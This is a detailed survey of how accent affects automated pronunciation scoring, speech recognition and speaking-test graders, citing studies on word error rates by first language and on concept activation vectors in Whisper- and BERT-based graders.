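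Overconfidence may matter less for accents than for speech disorders. But these two corpora contain only non-native speech, so Choi and colleagues used the better-pronounced part of each as the standard instead of native speech. The learners' speech was therefore more familiar to their model than it would be to an app trained on Librispeech.

### Too harsh and too lenient

A biased posterior can lead the scorer to flag a correct phone as wrong, which is a false rejection, or to pass a wrong phone as correct, which is a false acceptance. The example suggests which accents lead to each error.

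False rejections should be most common when an accent moves a phone towards a neighbour but listeners still accept it, as with the "ship" vowel at 1.2. This can also happen to native speakers with regional accents. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (*Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2021) tested a recogniser trained on native Dutch speech and found that vowels it often got wrong for non-native speakers were also a problem for speakers from several regions of the Netherlands and Flanders.

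One source of false acceptances is a sound that shifts away from similar English phones, or one that English lacks but that resembles the expected phone more than any other. For example, a T with the tongue curled back, common in Indian English, probably still gets a high posterior for T. Whether this pronunciation counts as a mistake depends on whether the marker is judging accentedness or intelligibility.

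The second source is the labels, which developers usually take from a dictionary because they rarely have phone-by-phone transcriptions of their training speech. Many Americans say the Z at the end of "dogs" with hardly any voicing, which makes it sound close to S, but the label is still Z. A network trained on enough such examples learns that an S-like sound can be a Z, which may benefit a learner who says "soo" for "zoo". Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition*, suspect that models trained only on dictionary labels may memorise standard pronunciations instead of relying on the sound. Others have also reported leniency. One detector trained only on Librispeech missed most of the learners' errors, and a 2018 paper remarked that a neural acoustic model overestimated scores.

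A scoring system can be too strict on some sounds and too lenient on others for the same speakers. In *Evaluating Logit-Based GOP Scores for Mispronunciation Detection*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) scored the Mandarin speakers of speechocean762 by the highest logit of each expected phone and compared the share of errors with the human raters'. The system flagged the vowels of "bird" and "boy" and the weak first vowel of "about" far more often than the raters did, and the vowels of "cat" and "day", SH and Z less often. So a learner from this group might be wrongly corrected on "bird" but not corrected for saying "soo" instead of "zoo".

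These results can't show that the L1 is responsible, because the corpus has no native speakers and a single cut-off across all phones could produce similar mismatches. Parikh and colleagues used logits to avoid softmax, which raised the correlation with human scores from 0.29 for posteriors to about 0.45. On the same data, however, posteriors were slightly better for deciding whether a phone was right or wrong.

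*PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) measured the two mistakes on L2-ARCTIC for 13 systems. The table shows five of these systems and a human check, in which trained annotators re-marked 100 random sentences without adopting the original marks.

| | Correct phones flagged (false rejection) | Wrong phones passed (false acceptance) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 5.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 8.0% | 64.7% |
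| Azure pronunciation assessment | 11.0% | 55.4% |
| HuPER (phone recogniser) | 19.6% | 37.4% |
| MultiIPA (phone recogniser) | 48.6% | 16.2% |
| Human annotators | 8.4% | 49.2% |

Systems that pass fewer wrong phones flag more correct ones, and the commercial systems are on the lenient side. A product designer may prefer leniency, since learners lose patience with false alarms. But false rejections still add up, because most phones in the corpus are correct. At a false rejection rate of 11%, a ten-phone sentence with no errors would have about one phone marked wrong.

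The software's leniency is harder to interpret because human annotators also passed about half of the phones that the original team had marked as wrong. Many of those phones must therefore be borderline. On recordings of children, the same annotators passed only 21% of the marked errors. One phone recogniser, W2V2P-LV60, showed a similar difference, passing 57% of errors on L2-ARCTIC and 23% on the children's speech. Accented speech thus seems harder for both people and software to judge, and the difference between their error rates is the better estimate of the error the software adds. Azure's false acceptance rate was about 6 percentage points higher than the annotators', and its false rejection rate was about 3 points higher.

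### Phone errors by first language

The studies that separate speakers by background mostly report recognition errors rather than posteriors. Errors are a rougher measure because they appear only when a rival phone becomes the most probable, which in the two-vowel example means the vowel has fallen below 1.

In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two phone recognisers, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on English speakers in the United States. Non-native speakers from Latin America had the highest error rates, 5.7 percentage points above the average for ZIPA and 6.3 for WhisperIPA. Non-native speakers from Asia also had higher error rates than speakers from almost every American region, and the six regions hardly differed from one another. When Saha and colleagues stopped counting swaps between similar phones as errors, the Latin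 American gap shrank to 3.7 points for ZIPA and 3.4 for WhisperIPA.

The reference transcriptions in this test came from a program that converts text to standard pronunciations, so the test would count a correct transcription of a Spanish-accented vowel as an error. This is a serious weakness in a test of recognition, but it resembles what a pronunciation app does when it compares a speaker with a dictionary. The figures suggest that such an app would probably flag the Latin American group more often than native speakers, but they don't show how many of those flags a teacher would agree with.

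An older experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Ghorbani and Hansen (2019), in *Leveraging native language information for improved accented speech recognition*, trained a network on about 49 hours of American and Australian English and tested it on accents recorded under the same conditions. They used no dictionary or language model to correct the output, so the errors came directly from the network's probabilities. The network got 15.2% of the characters wrong for American speakers, 18.4% for Hispanic speakers and 31.9% for Indian speakers. After further training on 28 hours of Indian-accented speech, the rate for Indian speakers fell to 14.3%, below the original American figure. Their speech therefore contained enough information to be recognized, and the native-trained network had been misinterpreting it. The difference between the two accents also shows that "non-native" is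 too broad a category for measuring bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two phone recognisers on 192 English accents. The two differed only in whether the network had first learned from unlabelled speech in about 4,000 languages. This pretraining cut the average error from 11.2% to 8.8% and lowered it for 187 of the accents, by as much as 6.3 points for speakers of Lao. The error measure counts wrong features of a phone, such as voicing, so near misses count for less. Both recognisers had the same dictionary-based labels, so the pretraining apparently made up for part of what the labels leave out.

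### Accent inside the recogniser

A network could in principle remove the accent as it maps sound to phones, and the posterior would then hardly change. Several studies have examined networks' internal layers to see whether this happens.

Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ran six collections of accented English through four recognisers: two sizes of Whisper, Parakeet and Canary. They scored each L1's distance from English, then measured how far each recording's representation lay from that of the average native English speaker in every layer. In Whisper, recordings from speakers of more distant languages lay further from that average, from the early-to-middle layers through to the last ones. Parakeet and Canary also showed a strong link between the two distances. Speakers clustered by L1, and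 the clusters became more distinct in deeper layers. Word errors also rose with distance.

Fair-Speech and Canary were notable exceptions. In the Fair-Speech collection, errors fell as the L1 became more distant. All its speakers lived in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell the native speakers from the others were right only 58.8% of the time, so the L1 label may be a poor guide to how they sound. Canary's layers separated accents, but that separation was less closely linked to errors. The measurements also cover whole recordings, which differ in voice and pace as well as in phones, so they don't show which posteriors changed.

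Other studies also found that accent information remains inside speech models, but they differ on which layers hold it. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the layers of Whisper's largest version and identified four accents, three of them from countries where many people grow up speaking English, with accuracies between 95.7% and 99.2%. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) studied HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech, and found that accent was easiest to recover from the sixth and ninth layers and faded in higher ones. The results may differ partly because HuBERT isn't a speech recogniser. The two studies also extracted accent in different ways, so their layers may not be comparable.

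A network can also keep information about accent without using it. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined a Whisper-based grader, a model that gives a whole spoken answer a proficiency score. From one of its layers, a simple classifier could tell Gujarati speakers from everyone else with 88.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But they calculated that a change in the "Gujarati" direction would barely move the score. The 88.9% may be too high, because they measured it on the same 1,657 speakers they had trained the classifier on, and the layer has 2,048 values per speaker, which makes it easy to separate almost any group. The score's low sensitivity doesn't depend on the exact accuracy, though.

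A grader trained on human marks can learn to ignore an accent that examiners ignore. Plain Goodness of Pronunciation (GOP) has no such training step and takes the posterior from the last layer of a network trained to distinguish native phones, so any effect an accent still has on the logits there goes directly into the score.

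## Speech recognition errors inside speaking tests

Unlike an app that scores a sentence read aloud, a speaking test that asks "What did you do last summer?" doesn't have the words in advance, so many tests first run a speech recogniser over the answer and compute much of the score from its transcript. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) gives SpeechRater and the Linguaskill Speaking automarker as examples. Typical features are speech rate, pronunciation scores, and measures of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. Some newer graders take the audio directly.

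SpeechRater marks spoken answers in the TOEFL exam. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, describes how it measures pauses, words per second, the number of different words and many other features, then adds them up with fixed weights. The features can include the speech recogniser's average confidence in its transcript. A 2016 study put SpeechRater's word error rate (WER) at 23% on spontaneous non-native speech. Two people transcribing such speech typically differ on 15–20% of the words, so some of these errors are in speech that people also find hard to transcribe.

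### One wrong word, several features

Suppose a learner answers, "We went to the island by ship and the ship was slow." She takes six seconds and pronounces the silent S in "island". Most listeners would understand her. The table compares what she said with two transcripts a recogniser might produce.

| | Her words | "island" becomes "is land" | "island" goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 13 | 11 |
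| Words per second | 2.00 | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| Different words | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions an island | yes | no | no |
| WER | 0% | 17% | 8% |

If the recognizer writes "is land", she appears to speak faster and use a wider vocabulary than she did. But she loses marks for a grammar mistake she never made, and she gets no credit for "island" in a content score that checks for it. If the recognizer omits the word, every feature gets worse. The half second she spent on "island" also becomes a gap between "the" and "by", which a program that measures pauses from word timings may count as hesitation. The second transcript probably lowers her score more, although its WER is half as high.

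Errors like these add noise to everyone's scores. They bias the scores if they happen more often for speakers of one L1 than for equally good speakers of another, or if they push the two groups' scores in different directions.

Real errors fall heavily on words that matter to these features. *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity* (2021) tested a recogniser on spontaneous L2 speech from a school group and a university group. The word error rate was 18.2% for the school group and 17.3% for the university group, but ranged from about 10% to 30% between individuals. Most of the errors involved hesitation sounds such as "uh" and short grammatical words such as "a" and "the". Dropping "the" creates a grammar mistake in the transcript, and inserting "the" can hide a mistake the learner made.

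Recognisers often leave out hesitation sounds. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested several on conversations with English learners from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Parakeet had a word error rate of 13–21% but kept at most 4.2% of the learners' "um"s and "uh"s. It also got only about 54% of names right, which would hurt a content score. Whisper got more than three-quarters of the names right but kept at most 7.1% of the hesitation sounds. The reference transcripts came from another AI model, and a person checked only 750 of them, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors in the reference could not explain such a large gap. A fluency score that counts "um"s in these transcripts would make hesitant speakers look more fluent than they are.

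### Answers that tutors accept and recognisers get wrong

*CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset for testing speech recognisers on short spoken answers like those in learning apps. It contains about 43 hours of recordings from 138 adults from 54 countries, most of them L2 speakers. The script has 2,244 question-answer pairs. Some answers are deliberately wrong but sound like the right one, such as "in the motion" for "in the ocean". In the test set, 88 speakers read the same 222 answers, so differences between accent groups can't come from different wording. Three English tutors, from Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, rated the strength of each speaker's accent.

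Al-Ali and colleagues ran eight recognisers on the test set. Word error rate rose with accent strength, and was on average about twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech. The ratio ranged from 1.4 to 2.3 across recognisers. By language family, speakers of Japanese, Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo languages had the highest error rates.

The tutors also judged whether the pronunciation in 402 recordings was acceptable. Whisper large-v3, the best system on this measure, made recognition errors in about 40% of the accented answers they accepted. The figure was 48–68% for five NVIDIA models and 71–80% for two wav2vec2 models. A reading app that checks answers against the transcript would falsely reject the answers with these errors.

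The ranking roughly follows the training data. Both wav2vec2 models learned to transcribe from the 960 training hours of Librispeech, and one had further training on Libri-Light, a much larger set of LibriVox recordings. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Model design also matters. Three of the NVIDIA models had the same training data and differed only in how they turn sound into text, and their overall WERs were 14%, 15% and 20%. The two wav2vec2 models had WERs of 24% and 34%, compared with 13% for Whisper. The training data may explain much of that gap, but the CARB results aren't enough to tell how much.

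The 40% figure is also based on only two speakers, who made all 402 recordings, and the three tutors agreed on only 68% of those recordings. More than half of the test answers are single words. Recognisers get single words wrong between 34% and 68% of the time across all speakers, because they have no context to use. Al-Ali and colleagues conclude that the bias comes purely from accent, but that conclusion is too strong without the same figure for a native speaker reading the same answers. The doubling of WER is better evidence because it comes from 88 speakers.

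Other recordings show larger gaps, but with weaker controls. For *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) recorded 57 people in Nepal over the web. Each person read 21 prompts and then spoke freely once. About half of the prompts were designed to cover the sounds of English, and the rest were on topics such as science and history.

| | WER on Librispeech | WER on Nepali-accented English |
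|---|---|---|
| Conformer Small | 3.7% | 46.0% |
| Conformer Large | 2.2% | 38.3% |
| Whisper Small | 3.4% | 55.0% |
| Whisper Large | 3.0% | 38.2% |

Dahal and Dahal took the Librispeech figures from the models' official documentation and warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accent. The two sets differ in their texts, their microphones and possibly the rules for comparing transcripts, such as whether "11" matches "eleven". Noise is an unlikely explanation, since 93% of the sessions were clean or mildly noisy. But the 38% error rate is about three times Whisper's rate on CARB, where many speakers also had strong accents, so something besides accent probably contributes.

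The same pattern appears in Spanish. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested six recognition systems on online Spanish classes in which the learners were native English speakers. The best system had a word error rate (WER) of 12.8% for instructors and 22.9% for learners, and the worst had 29.0% and 54.3%. The gap was 10 percentage points for the best system and 25 for the worst, but learners' error rates were about 1.8 times as high as instructors' in all six. Accent is only one possible reason, since most of the sessions were for beginners, who also hesitate, restart and make grammar mistakes.

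### Smaller gaps, and native speakers with more errors

Newer recognisers can do much better on accented English. Some combine a network that processes the audio with a large language model (LLM) that writes the text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these with three sizes of Whisper and one wav2vec2 model. One test used Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of read sentences whose speakers report their own accents. The table shows the WER for five of the nine models.

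| | US | Canadian | Indian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 (trained on Librispeech) | 16.4% | 11.8% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.5% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.8% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.8% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

The gap in word error rate (WER) between Indian and US accents was 8.8 points for the model trained on Librispeech, but only 2.0 and 1.4 for the last two models. Switching recognisers could therefore remove much of the gap, at least for clear recordings of read sentences. With moderate background noise, Qwen3's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US ones, so the gap may be larger for candidates tested in noisy rooms.

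Whisper-large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than the smaller Whisper-medium because it sometimes wrote words that nobody had said. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", and on other recordings it repeated a phrase over and over. These episodes are rare but long, so the 19.0% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5% to 43.5%. In a speaking test, a repeated phrase could add dozens of words to the transcripts of some candidates' answers but not others.

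The same study found higher word error rates for native English speakers than for most L2 speakers on Fair-Speech, a dataset of recorded voice commands. With Whisper-large-v3, the rate was 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, it was 5.1% and 4.6%. At face value, these results contradict the other studies in this section.

Ginjala and colleagues attribute them to ethnicity. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers, and they make up a disproportionate share of the native speakers in Fair-Speech. With Qwen3, the WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. A group that was 40% Black and 60% White would average 5.1%. The real group is more mixed, but an average for "native speakers" can still hide large differences between ethnic groups.

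Herron, Richard and colleagues (*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2026) tested this explanation on three recognisers by separating native English speakers by ethnicity. On all three, Black native speakers had a higher WER than every other group. Among the other speakers, native speakers did not have a consistently higher or lower WER than non-native speakers.

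Even then, L2 speakers in Fair-Speech have no clear disadvantage. Many of them may have only a slight accent, since listeners in the study by Cheng, Clemmensen and Das could barely tell them from native speakers. The corpus is therefore weak evidence about learners with strong accents. It does show that systems trained mostly on native speech can still work poorly for some native speakers, probably because some varieties of English are scarce in the training recordings.

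### Recognisers that correct the learner

A recogniser can also mistakenly write what the learner should have said. In one example from *LearnerVoice* (2024), a collection of learners' spontaneous English, the speaker said "i seems to be affected" and Whisper wrote "i seem to be affected".

This happens because a recogniser weighs the sound against how likely the words are. In the classic design, it picks the words W that maximise

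P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how common they are in the training text. Suppose a learner says "she go to school", and the sound fits "go" five times as well as "goes". If "she goes" is 100 times as common as "she go" in the training text, the recogniser scores "goes" 20 times higher than "go". (The figures are invented.) Whisper learns both measures within a single network, but the effect is similar.

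Accent can change whether a grammar mistake loses a mark. If another speaker makes the same mistake in a voice like those in the model's training data, the sound might fit "go" 200 times as well as "goes". Even with the recogniser's preference for "goes", "go" is then twice as likely, so the recogniser writes "go". The second speaker therefore loses a grammar mark that the first keeps. A strong accent helps in this case, but the same preference for common words would hurt a learner who correctly says an unusual word. The studies discussed here don't measure how often either happens for different L1s.

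Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024), in *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, measured how often recognisers lose learners' mistakes. They recorded 85 hours of spontaneous English from 327 pupils in German-speaking Switzerland, mostly aged 9 to 14, and had transcribers mark every word with a mistake in grammar, word choice or pronunciation. Their measure counts only those words:

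WEPR = (S + D) / N

N is the number of marked words, S is how many the recogniser replaced, and D is how many it left out. If it replaces 40 of 100 marked words and leaves out 10, the WEPR is 50%. Although the name stands for "error preservation rate", a lower figure is better.

Michot and colleagues compared seven existing recognisers and found large differences in how many of the pupils' mistakes they kept in their transcripts. A model the researchers trained further on the pupils' own speech kept many more. The researchers had expected models without a language model, such as wav2vec2, to keep more mistakes because those models depend more on the sound. If so, the recogniser with the lowest word error rate isn't always the best one for scoring grammar.

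In a working test, SpeechRater's recogniser failed to capture 70% of non-native speakers' grammatical errors, according to an internal study published in 2019 and cited by Kwako. A grammar score based on its transcripts would miss most of these errors, and would probably be too high for the candidates who make the most mistakes.

Giving the recogniser the question can make this worse. In the CARB experiments, Al-Ali and colleagues joined the recording of each question to the recording of its answer. WER fell by 2–8%, with the largest gains for single words and for medium and heavy accents. But every model replaced deliberately wrong answers with the expected ones more often. A learner who answers "Where does an ocean fish live?" with "in the motion" may therefore get credit for "ocean".

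### Do the errors reach the score?

Speech recognition errors alone don't show that a test's scores are biased. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) found that word error rate fell steadily as learners' proficiency rose in all five systems it tested. Weaker speakers hesitate more and make more mistakes, so a high error rate partly reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. To find bias, researchers have to compare speakers who are equally proficient in English.

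Kwako compared speech recognition errors across first-language (L1) groups using recordings from ELPA21, an English proficiency test used by a group of US states. He chose 1,000 pupils, 50 from each of ten L1 groups in grades 2–3 and the same in grades 9–12. He transcribed their answers by hand, ran the recordings through Amazon's transcription service, and used a linear model to adjust each group's word error rate (WER) for the pupils' overall English proficiency.

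In grades 9–12, the average adjusted word error rate (WER) was 16.5%. Only Vietnamese speakers, at 26.3%, and Arabic speakers, at 9.1%, differed significantly from that average. In grades 2–3, no group differed significantly. Vietnamese speakers also had higher error rates with Microsoft's and Google's services and on L2-ARCTIC, but the Arabic speakers' advantage didn't appear on L2-ARCTIC. The adjustment makes it unlikely that the Vietnamese pupils' higher error rate simply reflected weaker English.

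Kwako then checked whether the errors changed the scores. He trained BERT, a language model that reads text, to predict human raters' scores from Amazon's transcripts of recordings from about 15,000 pupils. BERT's scores closely matched the raters'. The score differences between L1 groups with the same proficiency on the rest of the test were also similar, and in grades 9–12 BERT increased them by only 0.025 standard deviations on average. Vietnamese speakers, who had the least accurate transcripts, tended to score slightly better than equally proficient speakers of other languages. Kwako concludes that transcription errors weren't the source of the bias.

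This is the best evidence that a large gap in transcription can leave scores almost unchanged, but it applies to scoring based mainly on content. The ELPA21 raters judged mostly what test takers said, and a few wrong words often don't hide what someone is describing. BERT was also trained on transcripts that contained errors from Amazon's recogniser, so it could learn to tolerate the common ones. It didn't use speech rate, pauses or the recogniser's confidence.

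Scoring systems that use the speech recognizer's word timings and confidence values may be more exposed to recognition errors. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a grader for 90-second role-plays by learners from ten Asian L1 backgrounds. According to the paper, word timings and confidence values get worse on the weakest and most accented speech, which may make them less reliable for some L1s than for others. The correlation between the grader's predictions and the human scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across L1 groups, but each group had only 4 to 20 speakers, so chance could explain much of that range.

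## Accent effects in graders built on large speech models

Some newer graders run the whole answer through a large pretrained model, which turns it into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. They compute the score from this vector rather than from expected phones or hand-picked features such as speech rate. The numbers have no labels, so a developer can't look up which of them reflect a learner's grammar and which reflect her accent.

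### From an answer to a score

Labroo and colleagues examined two such graders, one that takes only text and one that also takes sound. The text grader passes a Whisper transcript to BERT, the language model Kwako also used, which turns it into vectors. A pooling step merges these into one vector. A small network reduces that vector to 600 numbers, then to 20, and computes the score from those. Fine-tuning adjusts BERT and the small network to bring the scores as close as possible to examiners' marks.

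The sound grader is based on Whisper. Whisper's encoder turns the recording into vectors, and its decoder processes the transcript using those vectors. The result reflects both what the candidate said and how they said it, and a small network again converts it into a score. On a test of business English marked from 0 to 6, the text grader's scores correlated with the examiners' at 0.756 and the sound grader's at 0.786. About four in five of each grader's scores were within one point of the examiner's.

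A developer can also skip the fine-tuning and give an audio language model a recording with a written prompt, such as "Rate this speaker from 1 to 7". The model responds with a number. This is much cheaper because it needs no scored recordings.

Bias can enter these graders during pretraining or fine-tuning. The pretraining material is huge and poorly documented, so a model may have picked up unintended associations between accents and ability. Fine-tuning can add others. If most of the Dutch speakers in the marked recordings have high marks, the grader can reduce its training error by giving extra points for anything typical of Dutch speakers, and a weak Dutch speaker will later get those points too. Fine-tuning can also remove bias if the examiners ignore accents, but a model that is only prompted does not get that training.

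### Accurate transcripts and unequal scores

A more accurate transcript doesn't guarantee a fairer score, even though the model produces both from the same vectors. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das found that recognisers' internal layers still separate speakers by L1. Accent information in the vectors doesn't change the transcript as long as the right word remains the most probable, but it can raise or lower the score, as any feature of the vector can.

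One way to reduce accent effects is to give the model only the transcript, so that the same words get the same score in any accent, apart from random variation in the model's output. But the grader would also lose the learner's pronunciation and pauses, which many tests are meant to measure. Adding the pauses to the transcript may not recover much of what is lost. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* tried this with one text model, DeepSeek-chat, and the model's fluency scores didn't improve. The main test had only 130 samples, so it could only rule out changes larger than about 0.10 to 0.15 in the correlation with human scores.

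Equally accurate transcripts can also lead to unequal decisions for reasons other than accent. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested software in the UK that screens speech for signs of cognitive decline. Word error rates didn't differ significantly between monolingual and multilingual speakers, but the software wrongly flagged 28–37% of the healthy multilingual speakers and 12–16% of the healthy monolingual ones. Models that used linguistic features were more accurate overall but more biased. The bias may come partly from what people talked about, such as places or British prime ministers, so a grader that uses only transcripts could have the same problem.

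### Bias that changes with the task

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) tested 12 audio language models on human recordings from two sources. The Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph, provided 406 speakers with six first languages: Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. From L2-ARCTIC, the study used 400 sentences that every speaker had read. The models performed five tasks for each recording, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or playing a senior HR manager who assesses a job candidate. A second model then extracted key attributes from each answer, such as hobbies or recommended pay.

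The bias score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the answers for each L1 group are from the average across groups. With two groups, for example, a model that suggests hiking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and cooking to the rest, would score 20. The table shows the average over the 12 models.

| Task | Speech Accent Archive | L2-ARCTIC |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest three hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 |
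| Advise a luxury shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Cast a film role | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Assess a job candidate | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The candidate task is the closest to marking a speaking test, and the models showed the least bias on it. On the archive, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 22.5 for hobbies and exactly 0 for candidates. The 0 probably means that it gave nearly everyone the same assessment, which would be unsurprising because the speakers were reading a set paragraph, not answering an interview question. Only one of the 12 models showed a statistically significant accent effect on the candidate task with the archive. Seven did with L2-ARCTIC, perhaps because each L2-ARCTIC speaker contributed 400 recordings instead of one, which makes small effects easier to detect.

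VIBE sorts answers into categories, which may hide differences that a numerical score would pick up. A low figure on its candidate task therefore doesn't show that a grader would treat all accents alike. VIBE also counts any difference between groups as bias, so its figures don't show which group fared worse.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found an accent effect in speech models' advice rather than their scores. It gave three models the same content in six accents and compared the helpfulness of their answers. Answers to Eastern European-accented speech won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons and did worse than those for every other accent. With LFM2-Audio, answers to Southern British speech, the best-served accent, averaged 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than answers to Eastern European-accented speech. With Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the best and worst accents was only 0.14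 points. The models were about equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie. A learner who uses such a model as a tutor could therefore get worse advice without noticing anything in its tone.

Accent effects tend to be smaller in tests with fixed answer options. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), nine audio models answering multiple-choice questions were fairly robust to demographic factors, and more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias, found almost no effect of accent on Qwen2-Audio. But in VIBE, the same model had one of the larger effects in the shopping task, at 19.9 on the archive. Developers should therefore test a grader for accent bias with the exact task, prompt and scale that learners will get.

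*VoiceBBQ* also found that LLaMA-Omni's answers did vary with the speaker. The paper suggests this is because LLaMA-Omni uses Whisper's audio encoder unchanged, while Qwen2-Audio's training seems to have made the same encoder less sensitive to voices. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Looking for an accent inside a grader

All of these tests compare outputs. Researchers with access to a grader's internal numbers can also look for the L1 there, using concept activation vectors (CAVs). A CAV is a direction in a layer of the network that corresponds to something people can name, such as "Dutch speaker". The method comes from image recognition, where researchers used it to show that a classifier associated "female" with "apron". Wei, Gales and Knill adapted it to speaking tests in 2021 and showed that it could find an L1 bias they had deliberately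 put into a grader.

Labroo and colleagues applied it to their two graders in four steps:

1. They ran the answers of 1,657 candidates through a grader and recorded the numbers at one layer.
2. They trained a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates Dutch speakers from everyone else. The CAV is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the Dutch side.
3. For each candidate, they calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the layer's numbers would raise the score fastest.
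4. They measured the angle between the CAV and each gradient, and averaged the results.

The classifier's accuracy shows whether the layer holds information about the L1, with 50% being no better than guessing. The angle shows whether the score depends on it. For a CAV d and the gradient g of each of N candidates, the sensitivity is

B = (1/N) × the sum of (1 − cos(d, g))

A value of 1 means the two directions are at right angles, so moving a candidate slightly in the "Dutch" direction leaves the score unchanged. The move raises the score if the value is below 1 and lowers the score if the value is above 1.

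Suppose a layer has only two numbers, a and b, and the score is 0.8a + 0.6b. The gradient is then (0.8, 0.6) for every speaker. If Dutch speakers differ from others by having a higher a, their CAV is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.8 and B is 0.2, so sounding more Dutch raises the score a lot. If they differ by having a higher a and a lower b, with a CAV of (0.6, −0.8), the cosine is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and B is 1. Sounding more Dutch would then leave the score unchanged, even if the classifier could identify every Dutch speaker from a and b.

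The classifier could identify several L1s besides Gujarati from Whisper's larger layer, with accuracies of 88.5% for Dutch, 81.8% for Polish, 81.5% for Thai and 80.7% for Arabic. With BERT, accuracy was about 66% for Dutch and close to 50% for most other languages. This makes sense, because BERT receives only the words in the transcript. Labroo and colleagues compared the graders on Dutch and Gujarati, the only two L1s the classifier could identify from both BERT layers.

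The table shows the sensitivity B for these two and, for comparison, for reaching three levels of English on the European A1–C2 scale.

| | BERT, 600 numbers | BERT, 20 numbers | Whisper, 2,048 numbers | Whisper, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| B1 or above | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| B2 or above | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
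| Gujarati | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Whisper's larger layer provides the best evidence that a grader can contain information about a speaker's L1 without using it. In that layer, the values for Dutch and Gujarati are closer to 1 than those for any of the three levels of English. Fine-tuning on examiners' marks may explain why this grader doesn't use L1, but Labroo and colleagues didn't test this.

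The evidence from Whisper's smaller layer is weaker. The value for Dutch is 0.89, about the same as for the three levels of English. The grader's scores follow the examiners' marks quite closely, so a value this near 1 can't mean that a trait has no influence.

BERT shows the opposite pattern. It contains much less information about L1, but its score became far more sensitive to the Dutch direction between the two layers, from 0.91 to 0.52. In the smaller layer, the Dutch direction was more closely aligned with the score than the direction for reaching B1 was. So removing the sound from a grader's input doesn't guarantee that its score is independent of the speaker's L1.

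Part of this change may come from the size of the layers, because two random directions are usually closer to a right angle in larger layers. Their cosine is typically around 0.04 in a layer of 600 numbers and 0.22 in a layer of 20. The cosine for Dutch was 0.09 in the larger BERT layer and 0.48 in the smaller one, about twice the chance level in both. This comparison is rough, because a real network doesn't spread its information evenly over all its numbers. B also measures only direction, so a B of 0.52 doesn't show how many points Dutch speakers gain.

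### The Dutch speakers' higher marks

The larger problem is that Dutch speakers did better on the test. Examiners gave the 135 Dutch speakers an average of 4.46 out of 6, against 3.64 for everyone else. The Gujarati speakers averaged 3.31, which was 0.45 below the rest. In BERT's smaller layer, the Dutch direction raises the score and the Gujarati direction lowers it, which is consistent with the examiners' scores.

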